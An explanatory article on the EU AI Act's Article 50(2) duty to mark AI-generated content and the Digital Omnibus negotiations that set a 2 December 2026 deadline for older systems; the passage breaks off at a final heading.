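# The November 2026 Watermarking Deadline in the European Parliament's AI Act Vote

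## What the Parliament voted for in March 2026

On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted to give providers of generative AI until 2 November 2026 to comply with Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50(2) requires them to mark the images, audio, video and text their systems produce, so that software can recognise the material as AI-generated. The November date was the Parliament's opening position for talks with the governments of the member states, and the two sides settled on 2 December 2026 instead. The resulting act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the extra time only to systems that were already on the market before 2 August 2026. Newer systems had to comply from launch.

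### The AI Act and the Omnibus

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright and places heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include those used in sensitive fields such as employment, border management and critical infrastructure. Article 50 addresses the risk that people will mistake a machine for a person or an invented picture for a real one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists impersonation, fraud and misinformation among the dangers in its non-binding guidance on the article, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

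The Act took effect in stages. The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. The general start date was 2 August 2026, which covered Article 50 and much of the high-risk regime, and the last provisions were due a year later. The high-risk timetable became hard to meet because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and several countries were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise those companies.

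On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a fix, the Digital Omnibus on AI. An EU "omnibus" is an act that amends several laws. The Commission packaged this one with separate proposals on data law and on digital wallets for businesses. The AI proposal became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the AI Act's general application date.

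Most of the Omnibus deals with subjects other than marking. It moves the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. It also widens the supervisory role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models and some AI systems, and softens the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI. The extra time for marking takes up one explanatory recital and one short paragraph, Article 111(4).

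### Providers, deployers, systems and models

The March vote concerned providers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definition of a provider, which is any person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The definition covers free systems as well as paid ones, and it includes companies based outside the EU, such as a California firm that offers its chatbot to Europeans. If a company modifies another firm's generative system with new training data and puts it into service under its own name, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new system, while the original provider stays responsible for the original one.

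A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A news organisation whose editors draft articles with a chatbot is a deployer, but its journalists are not separate deployers because they work under its instructions. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. A firm can be both a provider and a deployer, for instance if it builds an image generator and uses it to make its own advertising. An online platform that only hosts other people's content is neither, although the Commission strongly encourages platforms to keep the marks and labels that come with the content.

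The deployer's duties do not apply to private individuals. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this exclusion covers even someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. (A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.) The exclusion ends once the person regularly earns money from the activity.

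Article 50 applies to AI systems. An AI system contains a model, the trained part that turns a prompt into text or an image. According to recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. For example, a website chatbot is a system, and the language model that writes its answers is one component of it.

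The difference determines who has to act. If a start-up builds a picture app on a large laboratory's model, the start-up is the app's provider and must follow the marking rule. The laboratory has no duty under Article 50(2) if it supplies only the model. The start-up may rely on marks that the model already puts into its pictures, but it must be able to demonstrate that those marks are good enough. For this reason, the Commission encourages model makers to build marking in even where the law does not require it. A company that makes both the model and the app can add the marks at either level.

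### A mandate is not a law

Under the EU's ordinary procedure, the Commission drafts a law, and the Parliament and the Council must then adopt the same text. Citizens directly elect the Parliament's members (MEPs), while the Council is made up of the member states' governments. Each body usually settles its own position first, and their negotiators then meet with the Commission in sessions called trilogues. The Parliament's position, called its mandate, is the text its negotiators bring to these sessions, and nobody expects them to secure all of it. Both bodies then hold a final vote on any compromise the negotiators reach.

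The Council reached its position on the Omnibus first, on 13 March 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament adopted position on Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. In the Parliament, the committee responsible for the internal market and consumer protection shared the file with the committee responsible for civil liberties, justice and home affairs. They adopted a joint position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The committees agreed with the Commission that providers needed more time to meet the marking requirement, but they supported a shorter delay. The Commission had proposed 2 February 2027, six months after the general date. The committees chose 2 November 2026, three months after it, as the Parliament's press office announced in *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

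The full Parliament adopted the position eight days later by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026) reported that the plenary largely confirmed the committees' text and that the negotiators had planned their first political meeting for the day of the vote.

The March vote set the Parliament's negotiating position, so anyone who planned around 2 November because of the March headlines was relying on a proposal. The Parliament's own summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, records that the file went back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions. The Parliament voted again on 16 June, once there was a deal with the Council. A footnote to that day's resolution, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised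 rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), states that the new position "replaces the amendments adopted on 26 March 2026".

Most of the March debate was about matters other than marking. The European Parliament's press release on the plenary vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, has only one sentence on the subject. The rest covers fixed dates for the high-risk rules, a ban on "nudifier" systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, and lighter duties for products already covered by other safety laws, such as toys and medical devices. It also covers help for firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small business, and a limited permission to process personal data to find and correct bias.

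The two MEPs who steered the file also emphasised other priorities in public. After the committee vote, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP group, talked about investment and clarity for companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, welcomed the nudifier ban. Neither mentioned marking in the statements Parliament released. The 569 votes were for a whole package, so they are very weak evidence of how strongly MEPs felt about November rather than December or February.

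### Why "watermarking" is the wrong word

Parliament's press office wrote that MEPs wanted to give providers until 2 November to comply with rules on "watermarking" AI-created content "to indicate its origin". Legal newsletters repeated this wording, including SCL's in *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026). It is useful shorthand, but it misdescribes the rule in a few ways.

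A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself that people do not notice but a detector can find. Article 50(2) requires outputs to be marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as AI-generated or manipulated, but it does not require a watermark. Recital 133 of the AI Act gives watermarks as one example of a suitable technique, alongside metadata, cryptographic methods of proving where a file came from, logging and fingerprints. The European Commission accepts a single technique or a combination, as long as the whole meets the law's quality standards. A provider could therefore comply in principle without a watermark, although whether the other techniques are strong enough by themselves is a difficult technical question.

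The phrase "to indicate its origin" also slightly overstates the requirement. Providers only have to make it possible for someone who checks a file to learn that AI generated or altered it. They need not record who made the file, when, or what happened to it afterwards.

The shorthand also leaves out who got more time. The March press release did not mention that systems new to the market might be treated differently, so a reader could easily have concluded that every provider would have until November. When the press office announced the European Parliament's final AI Act vote in June, it added the 2 August cut-off but wrote that AI content would have to be "labelled in a machine-readable way". That phrase combines two duties that the AI Act assigns to different people. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI content in a form that software can read. Labelling falls to deployers under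 Article 50(4), and means telling people openly that a deepfake, or certain kinds of published text, came from AI.

The Commission's example of a Christmas card, with some details added here, shows the difference. Someone asks an image generator for a lifelike picture of relatives who have not been in the same room for years. The generator's provider must mark the picture. It might use a watermark, shifting the colours of the pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that its detector looks for. It might instead use signed metadata, which is a note on the file's origin protected by a digital signature, or it might use both. The aunt who opens the card sees only a family photograph, which is lawful because the sender is a private person and has no duty to label anything.

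Suppose a travel agency makes the same picture with the same generator for an advertisement. The provider's duty has not changed. But the agency is a deployer, and if viewers would take the picture for a real photograph, the agency must add a visible notice. The European Commission expressly rules out relying on the hidden mark instead, because people must be able to perceive a label without any special tool.

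For text, the provider's duty is the same, but the deployer's is different. If a website publishes an AI-written article on EU policy that nobody has reviewed, the provider of the text generator must ensure that the text carries a machine-readable mark, and the website must tell readers that AI wrote it. A newspaper that runs the same article need not label it if an editor has reviewed its substance and the publisher takes legal responsibility for it. A spell-check would not be enough, because the European Commission wants the content reviewed by someone with the knowledge to judge it. The provider must still mark the reviewed text, because the exemption for editorial review applies only to the deployer's duty under Article 50(4).

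The extra time applies only to marking, so the travel agency and the website had to label their content from 2 August 2026, even if they used an old generator whose provider still had until December.

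## What Article 50(2) requires of providers

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The provision also sets out exceptions. The Omnibus gave some providers more time but did not change the wording of Article 50(2), as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows by inserting the amendments into the original text.

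Most of the detail comes from guidelines whose content the Commission approved on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before Article 50 began to apply. The covering note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready, and the guidelines were to apply only once adopted. By 5 November, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) listed them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages. The guidelines are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the article, according to a law firm's commentary, Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the article authoritatively, and it could disagree with the Commission, which has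 exempted several things that the article does not mention.

### Who has to mark

The duty covers narrow tools as well as general ones, so a company that sells only a voice cloner has the same duty as the maker of a general chatbot. Conventus Law pointed out in its commentary on the draft guidelines of May 2026 that the public debate about large models had obscured this.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, fall under the rule when they produce something for people to read, see or hear. If an agent writes a long email to a customer, its provider must mark the text. The European Commission does not require marks on the agent's intermediate reasoning or web requests.

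Article 50(2) can apply to a provider outside the EU even if it has never offered its system there, because the AI Act also covers systems whose output is used in the EU. Taken literally, this would include almost every image generator in the world. The final guidelines therefore say that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not trigger the duty by itself, a limit that Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) lists among the main changes from the draft. Suppose a Brazilian firm makes a picture tool for Brazilian estate agents, and a blogger in Lisbon copies one of the pictures. Article 50(2) probably wouldn't apply to the firm, but it probably would if the firm sold pictures to agencies in Lisbon.

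Systems that researchers build and use solely for scientific research are exempt, along with their outputs. The exemption ends when someone uses the system for anything else.

### Which outputs count

Article 50(2) covers only audio, images, video and text. The European Commission defines text as a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read for meaning. Video is a sequence of images over time, with or without sound. If there is sound, the provider has to mark both the images and the soundtrack. Virtual reality counts as video. Providers have to mark a finished 3-D scene, but not the underlying digital structure, such as a mesh of points.

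Synthetic content can be partly human-made. If an AI system alters a real photograph or adds three paragraphs to a human-written report, the result counts as synthetic unless one of the exceptions applies.

Some outputs fall outside the rule because the AI has not made or changed any content. A music service that uses AI to choose songs for a playlist creates no new audio. The same is true of a smart meter that only records electricity use, or a program that pulls dates and names out of contracts without summarising them.

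The Commission also excludes several kinds of content that Article 50(2) does not mention. These are source code, messages that pass only between machines, and very short outputs such as single words, image captions and button labels. It also excludes intermediate material in closed production workflows, so a film studio would have to mark the finished AI-made scene but not the test versions. The Commission reasons that the article's purpose is to protect people from deception, so it does not cover content people will not see, interpret or act on. This reasoning is sensible for messages between machines but weaker for image captions, which people do read and which can mislead them.

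The guidelines also set no length above which a text is no longer "short" and needs a mark. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* reports that the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out ways to comply, exempts texts of fewer than 200 tokens from watermarking. (A token is a word or part of a word, so this is very roughly 150 English words.) A 100-word product review could therefore be too short to need a watermark under the Code but much longer than any of the Commission's examples of exempt text.

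### Marked and detectable

The European Commission treats marking and detection as separate elements of Article 50(2), and both are compulsory. A provider that marks every file but gives nobody a way to detect the mark has met only one of the two requirements.

The mark must be machine-readable, meaning that software can easily find, recognise and extract it without human help. A visible "AI" badge in the corner of a picture would not be enough on its own, but the provider may add one, and it can help a deployer who has to label a deepfake.

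The provider must make a detector available to people who might come across the content, and the detector must give results that a person can understand. The Commission expects journalists, researchers, online platforms, public authorities and members of the public to use these tools. It wants providers to rely on publicly available industry standards so that anyone can build a detector, ideally one that runs on the user's own device. Where no such standard exists, as with watermarks at present, a provider may use its own detector or share one with others, but the Commission regards this as temporary.

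Article 50(5) requires the information to reach people "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". On a literal reading, almost no provider could comply by marking alone, because someone scrolling past a picture learns nothing from an invisible watermark. The Commission therefore interprets "first exposure" as the moment when a person decides to check a file and opens the detector. This makes the rule workable, but people who never check a file will not receive the information.

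Providers do not have to record who made a file. The Commission says that, under EU data protection law, they should not process information about the creator for this purpose. They should delete any other personal data once the check is done.

### The four qualities

Suppose a newspaper's picture desk receives what looks like a photograph of a flooded town but was made by an image generator. The generator's marking solution is effective, in the European Commission's sense, if it enables the desk to find the mark and tell that the picture is artificial.

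Reliability means accuracy in normal conditions, when the file is unchanged since it left the generator. The detector should find the marks that are there without raising false alarms. Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because most pictures a newspaper checks will be genuine. If a newspaper checked 1,000 pictures, 50 of them from the generator, a detector that caught 48 of the 50 and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the other 950 would raise 67 alarms, of which 19, more than a quarter, would be false.

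Robustness is accuracy after the file has been altered, for example when someone crops, compresses or screenshots the flood picture. The Commission also includes deliberate attacks, such as attempts to remove the mark.

Interoperability is the requirement that these solutions work together, so that someone can identify AI content regardless of which provider made it or which technique that provider chose. The picture desk does not know which company's generator to suspect, so if ten companies each have a detector that recognises only that company's marks, the desk has to try all ten.

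The Commission's definitions set no pass thresholds, such as a maximum rate of false alarms, and do not list the attacks that a mark must survive. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) argues that watermarks for language models are so varied, and change so quickly, that the four qualities are difficult to turn into concrete measurements. The definitions also overlap, since it is hard to see how a solution could be effective without being reliable.

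These qualities can also conflict. The European Commission's (2026) study of images and video found trade-offs between effectiveness, interoperability, privacy, accessibility and cost, and concluded that no technique offers a complete solution in every context. For example, a detector that anyone can download helps interoperability, but an attacker can also download it and keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark.

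### How feasibility and cost limit the duty

Article 50(2) requires these qualities only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the costs and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The United Nations University article cites a legal interpretation under which providers must adopt the best solutions reasonably available but need not guarantee the result. Similarly, the Commission's position is that a provider need not use a technique that nobody has developed or brought to market, or one that cannot work in its system.

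The Commission, however, calls feasibility an objective notion that does not depend on a provider's resources. The law firm Covington (2026), commenting on the same wording in the May draft, took this to mean that small providers cannot claim marking is infeasible merely because it is expensive for them. Cost does count separately, but the Commission links it to benefit. A provider may argue that a measure would cost a great deal and help people very little, which is a much stronger argument than a tight budget alone.

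The Commission uses "state of the art" to mean methods that the field already accepts as good practice, so providers need not adopt experimental research. But they must keep up as practice improves, so a watermark that was good enough in December 2026 could fall short a few years later without any change in the law.

This flexibility answers part of an early objection. The Center for Data Innovation's *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* (2024) warned that watermarking might be infeasible or ineffective for some media and urged the AI Office not to impose unworkable obligations. Providers may use other techniques where watermarks work badly, and need only do what is feasible. The objection still has some force, because a weak mark that satisfies the law may be of little use to someone checking a file.

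Whether a provider needs more than one technique is less clear than it was in May. According to Covington, a combination was necessary under the draft guidelines because no single technique currently had all four qualities. The final version leaves open the possibility that a single technique is enough. I don't expect many makers of ordinary image generators to benefit from the change, given the findings of the Commission's study of images. The companion study, the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), also describes limitations for each of the five approaches it covers.

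The European Commission asks less of providers of some low-risk systems. Metadata alone can be enough for a car's navigation system if technical barriers keep the output inside the car. Content that a video game generates in real time and nobody records may go unmarked if marking it is infeasible and the players know that the game uses AI.

Some industrial and business-to-business systems are exempt from the marking requirement. Their output must be strictly technical and intended only for a limited and predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations, with safeguards to keep it from outsiders. A manufacturer could use this exemption for AI-written repair instructions that only its own technicians see, but not for a manual that it sends to customers.

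The legal basis for this last exemption is fairly weak. The words "as far as this is technically feasible" limit how good a marking solution has to be, but do not provide for an exemption from marking altogether. The Commission relies on proportionality instead. A company with a lot of internal AI material might still prefer to mark it in case a court takes a stricter view.

### The written exceptions

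Article 50(2) contains three exceptions. A system need not mark its output to the extent that it performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime are also exempt.

The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example by correcting its grammar or format, without generating anything new. Editing that materially changes the content's meaning, style or intent is not standard. The Commission uses much the same test to decide whether an alteration is substantial, so the two exceptions largely overlap, and it gives a single list of examples for both.

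| Content | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar and spelling; translating | Summarising; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Photographs | Small colour corrections; removing red-eye or dust spots | Adding or removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| Faces and bodies | Blurring a face | Replacing a face; changing body shape or skin colour |
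| Sound | Reducing noise; transcribing a conversation | Imitating a particular person's voice realistically |
| Video | Steadying a shaky clip; adding automatic transitions | Showing realistic events that did not happen |

As an exception to the entry on voices, a person who has lost the ability to speak may use a synthetic copy of their own voice without a mark, because the system only passes on what that person wants to say.

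Public authorities other than the police can also use the crime exception if a law authorises the activity, sets out its purposes and protects the rights of third parties. The law does not have to name the particular AI system. For example, an investigator might generate an unmarked profile picture for an undercover account, but if the same office used the same system to illustrate a recruitment leaflet, that picture would need a mark.

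Article 50(2) and Recital 133 differ on how to treat a system that both edits and generates. Recital 133 exempts systems "performing primarily an assistive function", which suggests classifying the product as a whole. A word processor with a spell-checker and a "write this for me" button might then be entirely exempt. The article uses the words "to the extent", which suggests assessing each use separately. The Commission takes this view, applying the exception to minor edits and the duty to everything else. Its reading is stronger because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

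### Borderline cases

If a student asks a chatbot for a 1,000-word essay, the provider must mark it. If the student writes the essay and asks the chatbot only to correct the spelling, the exception applies. What the European Commission calls "minor stylistic polishing" falls between these cases and is exempt as long as it does not change the substance, meaning, style or messaging. I expect disputes over this condition because polishing a text without changing its style is difficult.

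A provider can avoid the problem by marking everything, because Article 50(2) does not forbid marks on exempt text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to have partly done this. According to the United Nations University article, text that people ask Claude to proofread or translate can carry Claude's mark even when the ideas came from elsewhere. The drawback is that a mark in the student's essay does not establish who wrote it.

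Covington reported that the Commission's May draft required AI translations to be marked, but the July text exempts them. Article 50(2) exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input "or the semantics thereof". The argument for including translation is that a good translation keeps the meaning of the original. However, the system has generated every word, and the natural reading of "do not alter A or B" is that both must stay the same. A translation plainly changes the text. The Commission gives no reasons for its change of position, so this is one of the points on which a court is more likely to disagree with it.

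The exemption is also limited to text. If a broadcaster translates an interview into German subtitles, the subtitles need no mark, but if an AI system then dubs the interview in a realistic copy of the speaker's voice, the dubbed audio needs one.

**A colour-corrected photograph.** Brightening a dull holiday picture is standard editing, but darkening the sky over a protest until a calm afternoon looks threatening is not, because it changes the message. The Commission also reversed itself on colouring black-and-white photographs, which required a mark under the draft guidelines but not under the final ones. The software has to guess the colours, so a viewer could get the wrong idea about what someone wore, but the Commission evidently considers this minor.

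Whether a provider must ensure that a photograph is marked after a person is edited out depends on who was removed. If an editor removes a minister from a picture of a meeting, the picture misrepresents who was there, and the provider of the editing tool must ensure that it is marked. Removing a stranger from the far end of a beach may change nothing important, and the Commission's wording leaves room to exempt it. Because the software usually cannot distinguish between these cases, marking every removal would be the safer design.

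Program code needs no mark, and neither do its comments or configuration files. A long explanation of the code in ordinary prose does, because it is text for people to read. SVG files are harder to classify. An SVG file contains written instructions that a browser turns into a drawing, so it is both markup, which the European Commission exempts, and an image. Anthropic treats it as an image and attaches signed metadata, according to the United Nations University article. That seems right, because people see the drawing.

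**A product built on another firm's model.** Imagine a furniture shop with an app that places its sofas in photographs of customers' living rooms. The app carries the shop's name but uses another company's image model, which already adds a watermark and signed metadata. As the app's provider, the shop is responsible for the marks in the pictures its customers receive. If the app compresses each picture before sending it and this removes the metadata, the shop cannot use the model's original output as a defence. If the shop relies on the model maker's detector, it must ensure that the detector also complies. If the shop's staff instead used a finished image tool under its maker's name, the toolmaker would be the provider and the shop at most a deployer.

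The AI Act exempts most open-source AI systems, but not those that fall under Article 50. A company that offers a free, ready-to-use image program in the EU must therefore build marking into it, even if the program runs entirely on the user's own machine. A company that releases only the model has no such duty. Reed Smith notes that the final guidelines distinguish open-source systems from components more clearly than the draft did.

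Someone who downloads the bare model and connects it to an interface at home most likely has no duty to mark their pictures either, even if they share them, but this is less certain. The exemption for personal use covers only the duties of deployers, and a provider can be a natural person. The AI Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so on a very literal reading the hobbyist might be a provider who has to mark their own pictures. But a provider must also act under their own name or trademark, which hardly fits a private experiment, and the Commission's examples of own-use providers are all organisations.

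## How the extra time was negotiated and who received it

Article 111(4), which the Omnibus added to the AI Act, sets the deadline for providers of older systems to mark their output. It covers systems that generate sound, pictures, video or text and were "placed on the market" before 2 August 2026. Their providers must "take the necessary steps in order to comply with Article 50(2)" by that deadline.

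The Commission, the Council and the Parliament used the same wording for all of this and disagreed only about the date. The negotiators' working document of 8 May 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the three institutions' texts and the draft agreement side by side in four columns.

| Version of Article 111(4) | Deadline for older systems | Extra time after 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | 2 February 2027 | Six months |
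| Council mandate, March 2026 | 2 February 2027 | Six months |
| Parliament mandate, March 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Three months |
| Agreement, May 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Four months |

The Council gave up two months and the Parliament one, which left the result closer to what the Parliament wanted. All four versions have the same cut-off of 2 August, so a system launched in September would have had no extra time under any of them.

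The regulation does not explain why the negotiators chose December. They may have wanted the marking deadline and the nudifier ban to fall on the same day. The Council's mandate had set both for 2 February 2027, and the agreement moved both to 2 December.

### The case for more time and for less

The Commission proposed giving providers six more months so they could adapt their practices "within a reasonable time without disrupting the market". The committees' report of 19 March, the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept that recital but replaced "6 months" with "3 months". Recital 38 of the final text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the same reason for four months. The official reason therefore doesn't explain why any particular length was chosen.

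In the report's explanatory statement, Kokalari and McNamara, the two MEPs in charge of the file, support postponement, but they discuss only the dates for high-risk systems and do not mention marking.

The best practical argument for a delay was that the Code of Practice, which was going to be the most detailed account of how to comply, was still a draft when MEPs voted in March. The final version came out on 10 June 2026. Without extra time, providers would have had less than eight weeks to check their products against it and make changes. The November date gave makers of older systems almost five months from the final Code, the December date almost six, and the February date almost eight. The European Commission did not approve its guidelines until 20 July.

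Providers did not, however, legally need the Code in order to start. Codes of practice have "limited legal effect" according to recital 41 of the Omnibus, and they create no presumption of conformity, which means authorities need not assume that a company following a code complies with the law. Article 50(2) had been law since August 2024, and any company could have begun work on marking then. A delay also does lasting harm, because a picture generated without a mark will usually stay unmarked. These points favour a short extension, but the explanatory statement includes none of them.

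The Commission treated late guidance differently for high-risk systems, proposing that those rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the necessary support was available, and no later than a set date. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's account of the deal, notes that the negotiators removed this mechanism and fixed the dates. The marking requirement had a fixed date from the start. Providers could plan around that date, but it would not have moved if the Code had been delayed until September.

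Governments also cared about advance notice of the rules. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects comments that 21 governments sent in February 2026 on a draft of the Council's position. Ireland wanted fixed, predictable extensions. Finland opposed anything that would slow the Omnibus down, including new bans, because companies had to know the rules well before August. Denmark thought a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main aim, and asked for guidance at least six months before the relevant rules took effect.

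These remarks were general, and Denmark was thinking mainly of high-risk systems, but its six-month standard is also a useful test for marking. Six months from the final Code is 10 December 2026, eight days after the date the negotiators chose. Six months from the approval of the guidelines is 20 January 2027, and only the February deadline would have met the standard on that count. The Parliament's November date is too early under either calculation.

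*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January, takes no position on marking. It comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They invited lawmakers to consider keeping the existing timetable for some obligations, "e.g. on transparency". That passage concerns the duties of high-risk systems in Chapter III of the AI Act, which has its own transparency rules, rather than Article 50.

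The EDPB and EDPS recalled that they had objected as early as 2021 to exempting AI systems already on the market. Their objection concerned the clause for high-risk systems, which lets an old system stay outside most of the rules as long as its design does not change significantly. Article 111(4) is a much milder version of the same idea, since every older generator eventually had to comply.

The two MEPs declared whose input had gone into their report. The list includes companies that would have to mark content, such as Google Ireland, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models. It also includes organizations worried about the misuse of that content, such as the digital rights groups Access Now and EDRi, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Save the Children Europe. The declaration does not record what any of them wanted, so crediting the three-month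 figure to either side would be a guess. In 2024, the Center for Data Innovation objected more to the marking duty itself than to its start date.

### From the deal to the Official Journal

Cyprus held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2026 and negotiated for the governments. It reached a provisional deal with the Parliament's team in the early hours of 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The working document of the following evening still contained unresolved points, such as a note that the Commission had to supply the wording of a recital, but the sentence on marking did not change again.

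The Parliament's two lead committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, compared with 23 in March.

In the debate, Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". McNamara, also quoted in the European Parliament's press release, described the Omnibus as "extending certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". McNamara's description fits marking better, because the duty did not change and only older systems received the four-month pause.

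The Council adopted the text on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, the third day after publication.

This left little margin, because the AI Act made no allowance for older generators until the Omnibus was in force. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) transparency obligations* (2026), a law firm's commentary, sets out the default rule that Article 50 would bind every system within its scope from 2 August, regardless of when the provider had first launched it. If publication had slipped by two weeks, the maker of a chatbot from 2023 would have been in breach on 2 August and received its extra time only afterwards.

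The two institutions knew this. When they announced the deal in May, the European Parliament said they meant to adopt it before 2 August, though it mentioned only the high-risk rules due to start that day. Companies learned of this political promise twelve weeks before the date, but the law was published only nine days before it. Providers could not safely stop work on marking in May, and Finland's worry about late adoption proved reasonable.

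### Why some accounts say three months

Sources give the extra time as either three months or four. Four is correct, because recital 38 uses that figure and the period from 2 August to 2 December is four months.

The three-month figure was right in March, when it described the Parliament's position. The Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), used it accurately in a summary of the committees' report. Writers later applied it wrongly to the final date. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Transparency Deadline Compressed to December 2, 2026* tells providers that the deal cut their window from six months to three, but gives 2 December as the deadline in the same passage. These statements contradict each other, most likely because somebody updated the date and left the old duration in place.

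The slip has no legal effect, because Article 111(4) sets a specific date rather than a number of months. Another simplification on the same page, which describes 2 December as the deadline for Article 50's transparency duties in general, could have done more harm. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* makes clear that the extra time covered only Article 50(2). A company that relied on the page's description might have left its deepfakes unlabelled through the autumn.

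### Old systems and new ones

For example, a chatbot launched in the EU in 2024 and unchanged since was on the market before 2 August 2026, so its provider had until 2 December to start marking the chatbot's text and to offer a detector. The European Commission (2026) confirmed that the later date covers "the marking and detecting obligations".

An essay that the chatbot wrote in October could lawfully go out without a mark. Article 111(4) requires providers to "take the necessary steps" by December but sets no milestones. Even if that wording could be read as a duty to make progress before the deadline, an authority would struggle to penalise a provider for one unmarked essay. The article also doesn't require anyone to mark essays already written by December.

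The chatbot's provider still had to comply with Article 50(1) in August, because that duty had no extension. The provision requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

For example, a company that launched an image generator on 15 September 2026 had to mark every picture from the first day. An older rival could go without marks for another eleven weeks, even if the two products were equally good and equally popular. The usual defence of such a rule is that a company can build marking into a new product from the start, but has to alter an existing one while millions of people are using it.

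Only generators launched before 2 August received the four extra months. Since the deal was public from 7 May, a company with a nearly finished generator had a reason to release it in July.

The AI Act defines placing on the market as making a system available for the first time on the EU market, so launches outside Europe do not count. A generator that opened to Americans in June and to Europeans in September was therefore a new system for this purpose.

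The rule was hardest on small companies that build on models made by others. Suppose a start-up launched a greeting-card app in October, using an image model that a large laboratory had released in 2025. The app was a new system, so its pictures had to be marked at once. The laboratory had no duty to mark anything if it supplied only the model. If it also ran an older picture service, it had until December to mark that service's output. The start-up might have found that the model it was counting on to mark its pictures did not do so yet, and it would then have had to add its own marks or wait.

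Article 111(4) mentions only systems placed on the market, while the neighbouring clause on high-risk systems, Article 111(2), covers those "placed on the market or put into service". A bank that built a text generator in 2025 purely for its own staff would, in the Act's terms, have put it into service but never placed it on the market. Read literally, Article 111(4) gave the bank no extra time, so it had to comply on 2 August, four months before a company whose chatbot was already on the market.

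The same problem affects a foreign firm that sells its generator's pictures in the EU but has never offered the generator itself there. The firm must mark the pictures, but it has no system on the EU market that could qualify for extra time.

Lawmakers probably did not intend to be stricter with a bank's internal tool than with a public chatbot. Only the sentence's date changed during the negotiation, which suggests that nobody looked closely at this point. But recital 38 also refers only to systems placed on the market, and a court might hesitate to add words that appear in the adjacent paragraph but not in this one. The question will not arise for many of these internal tools, because some of their output is exempt from marking.

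Physical products raise a smaller difficulty. If a toy maker had sold a talking bear with a synthetic voice since the spring, a bear that left the factory in October would still count as new, because EU product law usually treats each item as placed on the market separately. For high-risk systems, recital 39 of the Omnibus avoids this result by applying the first unit's date to all later units of the same type and model. But the recital limits that rule to Article 111(2), and recital 38 has no similar rule for marking. Treating all the bears alike would be sensible, but the text does not guarantee it. The question hardly arises for online services, which make up most generators.

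### An old product with a new model

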